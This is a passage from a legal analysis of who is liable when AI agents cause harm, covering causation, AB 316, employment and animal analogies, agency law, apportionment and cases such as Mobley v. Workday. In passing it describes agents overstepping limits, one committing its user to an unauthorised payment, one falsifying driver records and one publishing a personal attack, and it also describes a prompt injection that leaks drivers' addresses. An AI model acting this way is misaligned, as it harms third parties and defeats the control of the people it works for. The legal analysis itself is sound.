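- Could unpredictable behaviour cause serious harm in this use?
- Can a person override the system's decisions?

The last two questions also bear on users, because the user often chooses the task and decides whether anyone can intervene. If serious harm is possible, Rane proposes that courts presume AI should not have replaced a human decision-maker, unless those who create and use the model prove otherwise. A hospital or a haulage firm would then have to justify using an agent at all, whereas at present the victim has to show that the hospital or firm was careless. The presumption would hardly affect a gym booking, but Bird's agent would do badly on the question about overriding because it could not undo the cancellation.

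Abungu would relax the foreseeability rules only in claims against developers. He rejects the idea that opacity and unpredictability are simply facts about AI. Developers choose large neural networks over simpler models that people can understand, because the large ones perform better, and he thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. His reform has three parts:

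- States whose rules on duty already favour victims should keep them.
- States that examine the particular injury at the duty stage should instead recognise a duty wherever the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent injures someone.
- Juries should go on examining the facts in detail when they decide breach and proximate cause.

Abungu's example is a hospital agent that ranks a heart patient too low on the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state where judges ask whether the particular injury was foreseeable, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this failure, and a judge might dismiss the claim. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the agent had injured someone in one of the three listed ways. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had tested the agent carefully.

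Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who oppose removing foreseeability from duty, argue that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu concedes that the point is persuasive but calls it incomplete. He replies that foreseeability would still matter at the stages after duty, that injured people deserve to have a jury hear their claims, and that developers might respond by building more transparent models.

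The reform would not create new liability for users, and its justification does not fit them well because they did not choose how to build the model. Users do choose how much freedom to give the agent, but a jury can already consider that choice when deciding breach. The reform would not help the displaced gym customer against anyone, because Abungu limits it to personal injury. Users might benefit from the reform, since a developer that cannot avoid the claim by arguing that it owed no duty remains in the case to share the damages.

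### When somebody else's wrong breaks the chain

A defendant can sometimes escape liability by pointing to a superseding cause, a later event so independent of her carelessness that it would be unfair to make her pay. The usual example is another person's deliberate wrong. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked into a street from a railway's derailed tank car, and a man struck a match and caused an explosion. The court held that the railway could be liable for its own negligence if he had struck the match carelessly, for instance to light a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

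A third party's deliberate wrongdoing does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington, DC, had let a building's security decline while crime there rose, and an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway. The intruder's crime did not excuse the landlord, because building security exists to keep such people out.

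Abungu describes an argument by Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland that even if a person made a mistake in handling an AI, the AI's unforeseeable actions will often break the causal link between that mistake and the harm. Courts have not settled whether an agent's act counts as a third party's. An AI is not a legal person, so its act resembles a machine's malfunction or an animal's behaviour more than a stranger's crime. The rat in *United Novelty* also acted on its own, and the company still lost. But people normally regard fraud as a deliberate choice, so if an agent defrauds someone, the user's lawyer would compare the agent to a man who strikes a match to start a fire.

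The classification should rarely matter for a knowing user. If her conduct was careless because the agent might act unlawfully, its unlawful act is the danger she should have guarded against, as the intruder was in *Kline*. The classification could matter more for a user who had no warning, but she would probably win anyway, because carelessness is hard to show without a warning.

People can intervene too. Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and the haulage firm's agent reads the page and sends drivers' home addresses to a criminal. The stranger's wrong was deliberate, so the firm has a credible argument that he broke the chain of causation. But such attacks are well known, and if the firm let the agent browse freely with access to personal records, a court could treat the risk of an attack as one reason that was careless.

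Krook suggests that a developer might make the same argument about a user who deliberately defeated its safeguards, saying that the user broke the chain of causation. He would allow this defence only if the developer could identify the user, prove what the user did and perhaps show that its safeguards were adequate. He would also limit it to sophisticated attacks, so that developers could not benefit from weak safeguards. If the defence succeeded, the victim could recover only from the user or someone else in the chain.

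### California's AB 316

California has barred one version of these arguments. Under AB 316, which came into force on 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil claim who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" covers private consumers as well as companies, so the statute would have applied to Bird if his pilates class had been in San Diego and the displaced customer had sued him there.

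AB 316 mainly stops a developer or user from arguing that the agent was an independent wrongdoer whose decision broke the chain of causation. A knowing user would probably have lost that argument anyway, but the victim no longer has to contest it. The statute does not itself make anyone liable, so the victim must still prove duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant keeps every other defence and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault.

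Courts will have to separate the forbidden defence from the permitted ones, and a good lawyer can often present the forbidden defence as a permitted one. If the haulage firm were in California, it could not argue that the agent decided by itself to invent a second driver, but it could argue that the agent had never altered a driver's record in 8,000 rotas and that no test, by the developer or anyone else, had shown any sign that it would. The permitted argument is about what the firm had reason to expect, and the cyclist can answer it with the three illegal rotas that the manager had already corrected.

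## How does the law treat people who use risky employees, animals or equipment?

The haulage firm's three illegal rotas would be just as damaging if a person had written them. Over centuries, courts have developed rules on what people owe others when they use a dangerous worker, animal or machine, and lawyers in cases about AI agents will argue from whichever rules favour their clients. Some of these rules depend on what the defendant knew about the danger, while others apply regardless.

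In outline, the US rules that depend on knowledge are these:

| Rule | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligent hiring, retention or supervision | A worker had a dangerous tendency. The employer knew of it, or would have known with reasonable care. Harm was foreseeable in the job the employer gave him, and the tendency caused it. |
| Negligent entrustment | The defendant supplied a car, gun or tool to someone she knew, or had reason to know, was likely to use it dangerously, and that use caused the harm. |
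| Strict liability for a dangerous domestic animal | The keeper knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and that tendency caused the harm. Careful handling is no defence. |

### Workers with a record

In 1984 Honeywell rehired Randy Landin, who had been in prison for strangling a colleague, and gave him maintenance work. Over the next four years he harassed and threatened several employees. In July 1988 one of them, Kathleen Nesser, found a death threat on her locker. Within three weeks, Landin shot and killed her in her driveway.

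In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), the Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the claim that Honeywell had been negligent in hiring an ex-offender who later killed Nesser. His job involved little contact with other people, and the judges worried that employers would stop hiring ex-offenders if the law treated them all as foreseeably dangerous. The claim for negligent supervision also failed, because he killed Nesser away from work. But the court let the claim for negligent retention proceed, because Honeywell knew how he had behaved since returning to the company, and a jury could find that it should have acted before he hurt someone.

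An AI agent fits this pattern quite well. Published evidence that a model sometimes breaks the law is like Landin's conviction, which was a reason to choose his job carefully but did not make employing him careless. The illegal rotas that the manager corrected are more like Landin's threats. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the same body of law when they argue that using a henchman may already breach a duty.

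Courts could be stricter about software than about employees in one respect. They tolerate some risk in hiring because ex-offenders need work, but switching off a bad scheduling agent deprives nobody of a livelihood. A court could reasonably expect the haulage firm to switch off the agent sooner than it would have to dismiss a person.

The claim could still fail on a technical point in some states. In *Schoff v. Combined Insurance* (1999), Iowa's Supreme Court held that an employer is not liable for negligent supervision unless the victim could sue the employee for what he did. Nobody can sue an AI, so the firm could argue that it is not liable for carelessly keeping the agent. The cyclist's best response would be to drop the comparison with employment and claim that the firm was careless in using a dangerous tool. A driver who knows her brakes are failing and drives anyway is negligent,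 even though brakes cannot commit a tort.

### A car in the wrong hands

In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a woman paid for her grandnephew's car although she knew he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and drugs. He crashed and seriously injured Peter Vince. The Vermont Supreme Court held that a jury could find her liable for negligent entrustment, and could also find the dealer liable because there was evidence she had told the salesman about the licence and the failed tests.

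A user who connects her bank account to an AI agent that has already spent money without her approval is acting much like someone who lends a car to a driver who keeps failing his test. On this comparison, a court would also focus on the user's decision about what the agent can access, because that is when she has most control. The haulage firm made that decision when it let the agent create driver records.

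But the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers people who supply a physical object to another person, and it protects against physical harm. A user who gives an agent a bank login is not supplying a physical object to a person. The rule fits better when someone supplies an agent to a human. A company that gives an unrestricted agent to a customer it knows to be a fraudster is in much the same position as the car dealer. That makes the supplier liable for the user's behaviour, but does not settle whether the user is liable for the agent's.

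### Animals that have bitten before

Courts have never excused an animal's keeper on the ground that the animal owes no duties, cannot commit a tort and has no money. An AI agent is more like an animal than an employee in these respects.

Anyone who keeps a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries its wildness causes. For a dog, the victim traditionally has to prove that the keeper knew it was dangerous. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), a leashed dog bit a twelve-year-old visitor in the face after its owner invited him to let it smell him. The family usually shut the dog in the kitchen when visitors came because it barked at them. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the barking and confinement did not show that the owners knew the dog was likely to bite. A user who knows only that AI makes mistakes is in a similar position to those owners.

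Many state legislatures have decided that dog-bite victims should not have to prove the owner knew the dog was dangerous. California, for example, makes owners liable even for a dog's first bite. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for AI agents, and what users knew would then matter much less.

Lawyers sometimes say that every dog gets one free bite, meaning that an owner may not be liable until they have reason to know the dog is dangerous. With an AI agent, that warning may come from an incident involving someone else's agent. Copies of the same model share tendencies far more than two dogs do, so an incident in Melbourne is evidence about an agent with a similar set-up in Ohio. This evidence goes out of date faster than evidence about a dog, however, because the developer may have retrained the model since the incident.

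The requirement that the tendency be abnormal for the animal's kind would protect many users. A farmer who keeps an ordinary bull is normally liable only if he is negligent, because bulls are usually that dangerous. An agent that breaks the law about as often as its competitors is like the ordinary bull. A henchman, or a model that breaks far more rules than others in the same test, is more like the dog with a history of biting. But this standard depends on how other agents behave, so if every agent on the market often broke the law, none would be abnormal.

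### Liability without knowledge

An employer's vicarious liability covers only torts within the scope of employment, but *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) shows how broadly a court can read that phrase. A drunken sailor, returning at night to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock, turned wheels that opened valves and flooded the dock. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the dock sank. The government had to pay the dock's owner, although turning the wheels was not part of the sailor's job. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities, such as those caused by sailors returning drunk from shore leave.

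If courts applied that reasoning to AI agents, the cyclist would not need the emails about earlier rotas. She would only have to show that the agent was doing the firm's work and did something that would be a tort if a person did it. The firm would find it hard to argue that breaking a rule to finish a job is uncharacteristic of AI agents.

People who hire an independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides for himself how to do the work, are usually not liable for his torts. But a hirer is liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and often for injuries from inherently dangerous work. There are also some duties that a hirer cannot pass to a contractor. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she ran into another car. She had no reason to expect the failure, because a mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier, but he had done the job badly. California's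 Supreme Court held her liable for his negligence, because the law required her to keep the brakes in working order whoever did the repairs. Courts could plausibly treat the haulage firm's duty to keep its drivers within the legal hours the same way. The firm would then be liable for a software supplier's carelessness as well as its own.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

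Using an agent seems to meet only part of the first condition. Some risk remains however careful the user is, because nothing guarantees that the agent will obey the law, but most tasks that people give to agents carry no high risk of physical harm. Agents are also quickly coming into common use. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. A court could likewise find negligence law adequate where a spending limit or an approval step would have prevented an agent's unlawful act.

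### Can anyone be vicariously liable for software?

Because an AI agent owes no duties, it cannot commit the tort that vicarious liability requires. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) excludes software more directly, in a comment that describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and therefore not agents in the legal sense. On that view, the user is liable only for her own carelessness with the program.

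In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior argues for applying the employer's rule to AI by analogy. She would treat the AI as the agent and the person or company behind it as the principal, who would be strictly liable for the harm the AI does. The AI would not have to become a legal person. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which would help those who cannot work out why a model behaved as it did. The rule would also make the people who profit from an agent pay for the damage it causes, which is a common justification for making employers pay.

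Kolt finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agency lawyer would ask whether the agent may use any website, when it must consult the user, and whether it may delegate to other agents. But Kolt doubts that pay and lawsuits, which help principals control human agents, will control software any better than monitoring will.

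Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, consider it a mistake to equate AI agents with legal agents. A legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. A disloyal agent may also lose his pay, have to reimburse the principal or even owe punitive damages, but such penalties do not deter software. They also worry that treating programs as people could lead to programs acquiring legal personality and protecting their owners from liability. They prefer technical limits. For example, an AI agent that wants to buy something online has to go through the shop's software interface, which can block an improper request, whereas a human agent who is told not to do something may do it anyway.

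The points about consent and penalties are good reasons not to expect agency law to control the software, but much weaker reasons not to make the user pay. If a delivery van hits a pedestrian, it makes no difference to her whether the driver consented to work for the company. The company pays, which gives it a reason to choose better drivers. The worry about legal shields is more serious, and it depends on which part of agency law a court borrows. The victim gains someone to sue if judges treat the user as an employer, but loses someone if they treat the user as the customer of an independent contractor.

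### Tools, joint plans and frolics

Yao borrows from both parts. He matches tool use, joint planning and drift with older rules, and he classifies each harmful step separately rather than classifying the incident as a whole.

| Arrangement | Closest older rule | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the user directs each step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
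| Joint planning: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning: the agent advises and the user acts | Professionals who rely on a consultant | The user if she ignored warnings, the developer if the system concealed its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim the user never accepted | An employee's frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

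The term "frolic" comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London. The master argued that the cart was not supposed to be there. Baron Parke told the jury that the master would have to pay if the servant had taken a detour while doing his master's work, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian. Yao's clearest example of an AI frolic is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though the user never asked it to.

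Yao would have courts read the agent's log to distinguish joint planning from drift. A harmful act would count as joint planning if a chain of steps connected it, as a means, to a goal that a person set, even if nobody authorised the act. Otherwise, the agent has drifted. Courts would also check whether the act was within the agent's permissions and whether it was risky enough that the agent should have asked first, though a very risky act can still count as joint planning.

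This explains his perhaps surprising treatment of a case that The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent worked on this overnight, writing to people with links to the forum and bargaining with a businessman from Switzerland. By the time Heyneman woke up, it had agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

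Nobody had authorised the sponsorship, but Yao classes it as joint planning because Heyneman set the goal of getting into Davos and the agent chose a sponsorship as the means, as a contractor would. Yao therefore places the fault mainly with whoever built or supplied an agent that could agree to such a payment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

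The result seems fair. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss tells him to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. He pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75, and he probably has implied authority to do so, because a reasonable person would understand the instruction that way. But hardly anyone would read a request for meetings as permission to spend 24,000 francs. The organisers' claim, however, would be for breach of contract, and contract law also protects an outsider who reasonably relied on something the principal did. If Heyneman had told the organisers that the agent spoke for him, he might have been bound by a deal he never wanted.

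Yao's other incident is harder to classify. In February 2026 a maintainer of a software project, who helps decide which changes to accept, reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and write a blog, with minimal prompts, and had not reviewed the post before it appeared.

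Yao divides the episode into stages. Giving the agent its tasks was joint planning. The agent moved towards drift when it began to write an attack, because nothing in its instructions called for one. On publication, Yao asks why the system let an agent post damaging claims about a named person unchecked. He would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator had knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. The developer or deployer might still bear most of the liability.

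The classification depends heavily on what the agent happened to write in its log. If the log showed that the agent was trying to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code, the attack would be a means to the operator's goal, and the whole case would be joint planning. Without such reasoning in the log, the same post would be drift. Yao accepts that logs may be incomplete or self-serving, and he would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

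The comparison with contractors also has flaws that matter for knowing users. The law can reasonably exempt a plumber's customer because the victim can still sue the plumber, who often has insurance. An AI agent can't be sued, so exempting its user leaves the victim with only the developer or deployer. Under the usual legal test, the hirer's right to control how the work is done also matters, even if she doesn't use it. A user can generally interrupt an agent, give it new instructions or withdraw its permissions at any moment, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. Exempting users who name a goal and leave the means to the agent would also reward vague instructions, which people tend to give when they delegate something unethical.

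Frolics matter less to a knowing user than Yao's table of doctrines suggests. A frolic ends vicarious liability, but it has no effect on the employer's liability for its own negligence. Landin was not doing Honeywell's work when he killed Nesser, and the claim for negligent retention still went ahead. If the operator of the coding agent had watched it write one abusive post and left it running, the maintainer could argue that the operator was careless, whether or not the second post was a frolic. Yao's discussion of the operator supports this argument because it also considers warning signs. He also thinks that users who switch an agent to an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning should bear more of the fault, although no such choice should excuse a developer for letting an agent invent defamatory claims about other people.

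### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

Yao presents his framework as a proposal that still needs testing against real judgments. Few such judgments exist, and the courts in the two best-known cases on responsibility for an AI system's acts both avoided the question of whether software can be an agent.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight on Air Canada's website after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt sought $880 from it at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

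The tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the chatbot's false statement was Air Canada's own. It dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it did not hold the airline vicariously liable. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, it negligently made an untrue statement, and the customer relied on the statement and lost money.

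Air Canada was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at the airline knew the chatbot was unreliable. The decision helps a customer who deals with a firm's AI, but it helps a stranger like the cyclist much less, because the cyclist relied on no statement. It also carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

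The American case is much bigger and far from over. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that every one rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it only sells software.

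In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue. Federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. It made no difference that software did the rejecting, because the test is which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performs it. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she distinguished Workday from the makers of spreadsheets and email programs because employers delegate no such responsibility to them.

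The agent in Lin's ruling is therefore Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, and not its software. The ruling interprets discrimination statutes, not the common law of torts. Workday's customers, who use the software, are not defendants, but Lin repeated the established rule that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else.

One of Lin's examples shows how much a user's knowledge could matter. Suppose a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an applicant could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew what was happening. Lin observed that if vendors could not be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for the screening. An employer that discovered what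 the tool was doing and kept using it would no longer be protected by its ignorance.

Nobody has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim as a group, after finding that Mobley had met the low bar for provisional approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 Workday failed to get the California-law claims dismissed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

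Workday's main argument should worry its customers. The company says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* similarly said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If that is right, any applicant who suffered discrimination has a claim against the employers that used the software.

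### The worker the firm should not have kept

Negligent retention is the best comparison for someone who knowingly uses an unreliable agent. A business may employ someone with a bad record, but it is liable if it ignored specific warnings or gave him a job in which he could foreseeably do harm. It can be liable even for acts that it never wanted and that fall outside the job. Vicarious liability would make the user liable even if she had no warning, so it cannot explain why her knowledge should matter. Liability for a dangerous dog does depend on the keeper's knowledge, but a keeper who knows of the danger is liable however careful he is. Under that rule, checking all of the agent's work would not give the user a defence.

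The comparison with employees fails in several ways. In states that follow Iowa's approach, the victim has to rely on ordinary negligence because the agent committed no tort. If the loss is purely financial, she may need a court to extend the New York decision about the investment bank that ignored its employee's dishonesty. Replacing the agent may not help. Honeywell could have found a maintenance worker who did not threaten his colleagues, but if the haulage firm deletes its agent and starts another on the same model, the new one will have the same tendencies. A firm that responds to a warning in this way has done almost nothing to reduce the risk, but a court that thought of the agent as an employee might treat the deletion as a dismissal and give the firm credit for it.

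The largest difference is that a human scheduler would usually be liable alongside the firm, while an AI agent cannot bear any of the cyclist's loss. If the firm is liable for only part of that loss, she has to recover the rest from the developer or someone else in the supply chain, or remain uncompensated for it.

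## How is liability divided between the user and the developer?

The cyclist can recover the rest of her loss from the agent's developer only if she has a separate claim against it, because the haulage firm's carelessness does not prove that the developer did anything wrong. She would probably argue both that the developer was negligent and that it sold a defective product.

### Suing the developer

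A developer can be careless at any stage of its work. It may train a scheduling agent on rotas that break the limits on hours, reward it for filling shifts without checking how it filled them, or skip the tests that would have shown the agent falsifying records. It may also run those tests and release the agent despite the results. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks courts can expect developers to use adequate data, guard against known risks and build agents that people can oversee. Most of the evidence on these points is in the developer's files, so the cyclist would need a court order to get it and an expert to explain it.

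Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the developer skipped a test that would have caught the fault in 40% of cases. The cyclist cannot show that the test would probably have prevented her injury, so under the usual rule she recovers nothing. Herbosch suggests applying the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, where some courts multiply the patient's loss by the probability that careful treatment would have prevented it. The cyclist would recover $40,000 on a loss of $100,000. US courts have rarely used this rule outside medicine.

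Product liability depends on the condition of the product. US law recognises three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: this particular item differs from the maker's design, like a car that left the factory with a cracked axle. Liability is strict.
- Design defect: every item is more dangerous than it should be. The victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.
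- Inadequate warning: the maker did not tell users about a risk that they needed to know about.

Most unlawful acts by AI agents would count as design defects, because the fault comes from training and every copy of the model shares it. The cyclist could propose an alternative design in which the agent cannot create driver records unless the customer turns on that permission. Herbosch would go further and treat bad training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. That would help victims a great deal, but it stretches the definition of a manufacturing defect, since a model trained on bad data is still the model that the developer decided to sell.

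The law is also unsettled on whether an AI agent is a product. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the *Restatement* on product liability covers "tangible personal property", which describes a car better than a subscription to a scheduling service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot go ahead where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The question arises again in Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, which includes two product-liability counts and two negligence counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts should apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the type of AI and the harm.

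Like negligence, product liability does not normally cover a stranger's purely financial loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil has warned that nobody may be legally liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Careless users and users who tamper

When the developer and the user are both at fault, juries in most US states assign each a percentage of the fault. The user's fault reduces the developer's share but seldom removes it, because a developer should expect some customers to be inattentive, to accept the default settings and to skip the warnings.

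Herbosch thinks developers should generally be accountable, but he objects to blaming them alone when the user understood the danger. His examples are a doctor who uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate, and a person who replaces her lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. He would hold users more accountable the more capable they are of making an informed decision. He also worries that developers will withhold useful but imperfect tools if they are liable for every customer's misuse. This is a good argument for making the haulage firm pay something, since its manager had corrected three illegal rotas, but it hardly applies to a consumer who could not have understood the risk.

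A developer may escape liability altogether if the user misused the agent in a way that nobody could have foreseen, or altered it so much that the alteration created the danger. In the New York case *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that a manufacturer that had designed its machine safely was not liable for injuries caused by a customer's substantial alteration, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

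In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a seventeen-year-old employee lost his hand. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. A federal jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to the manufacturer and 95% to the store, before any reduction for the employee's own carelessness.

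Other states protect manufacturers less. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded, even though the car had been modified.

A user who retrains a model so that it no longer refuses unlawful tasks is in much the same position as the employer who cut the hole. The model's developer would have a strong defence to a design claim in New York, but it might still have had to warn users. A user who finds wording that gets past the refusals has not altered the model, and developers know that people constantly try this. Such misuse is foreseeable, so it should reduce the developer's share of liability without removing it.

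### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the cyclist's loss is $100,000 and, for simplicity, that the exhausted driver was not at fault. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, which sold its agent to hauliers without testing whether it would falsify records. It assigns 30% to the haulage firm and 10% to the cyclist, who was riding without lights. She bears her own share, so she can recover at most $90,000. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which still follow an older rule, she could recover nothing because she was 10% at fault.

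Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, which is $30,000 for the firm and $60,000 for the developer. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $90,000 from the firm, which can then claim $60,000 from the developer. The firm loses $30,000 under either rule if the developer pays its share. Joint and several liability shifts the work of pursuing the developer, and the risk of not collecting, from the cyclist to the firm.

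Many states mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility, so the cyclist could collect $90,000 from the developer but at most $30,000 from the firm. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering. If $40,000 of the cyclist's loss were pain and suffering, the firm could have to pay 90% of the other $60,000 and 30% of the $40,000, for a total of $66,000.

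Now suppose that the developer is an anonymous publisher of open weights, and that the jury still assigns it 60%. Under several liability, the cyclist collects only the firm's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm pays her $90,000 and has a worthless claim against the developer for $60,000. A few states compromise by dividing an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The firm's share of the fault is three times the cyclist's, so it would take on $45,000 of the missing $60,000 and pay $75,000 in all.

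This result seems fair when the user chose to run an agent with no developer to answer for it. The firm could have checked who would answer for the software, whereas the cyclist had no say in which agent a haulage company used. But under several liability, a developer's absence can help the user, because her lawyer can tell the jury that most of the fault lies with the developer, who is not there to dispute it.

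Next, suppose the developer is a well-known company whose contract requires the firm to indemnify it, that is, to reimburse whatever the developer has to pay because of the firm's use of the agent. The cyclist did not sign the contract, so she still recovers $60,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the firm. The developer then bills the firm for the $60,000, so the firm ends up paying $90,000 even though the jury thought it half as much to blame as the developer.

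Such clauses are common in business software. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 required business customers, but not individual consumers, to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. Many courts will not read an indemnity as covering the developer's own negligence unless the contract clearly says so. Without such wording, the haulage firm might owe only its original $30,000. But the contract may also cap what the developer owes its customer. If the firm has had to pay the developer's share under joint and several liability, the cap could reduce how much of that share it can recover.

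The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks it is worthwhile for companies to agree on their responsibilities by contract even in California, because AB 316 still allows arguments about comparative fault. A small business should read the indemnity clause before it lets an agent write rotas.

Finally, suppose there is no indemnity, but the agent came with a rule that blocked changes to driver records, and the firm's manager disabled it because it slowed the agent down. A jury might put 80% of the fault on the firm and 10% on the developer, perhaps for failing to warn against disabling the rule. If the developer had given a clear warning, it might owe nothing, and the firm would bear the full $90,000.

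| | Several: firm's final cost | Several: cyclist receives | Joint and several: firm's final cost | Joint and several: cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Anonymous developer | $30,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Firm indemnifies developer | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Firm removed safeguards (80% at fault) | $80,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |

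The cyclist receives $90,000 unless she cannot collect from the developer and the state applies several liability, in which case she receives less. In all other cases, the dispute is over which company ultimately pays.

### The driver who trusted Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known US verdict to divide fault between the user of an automated system and its maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

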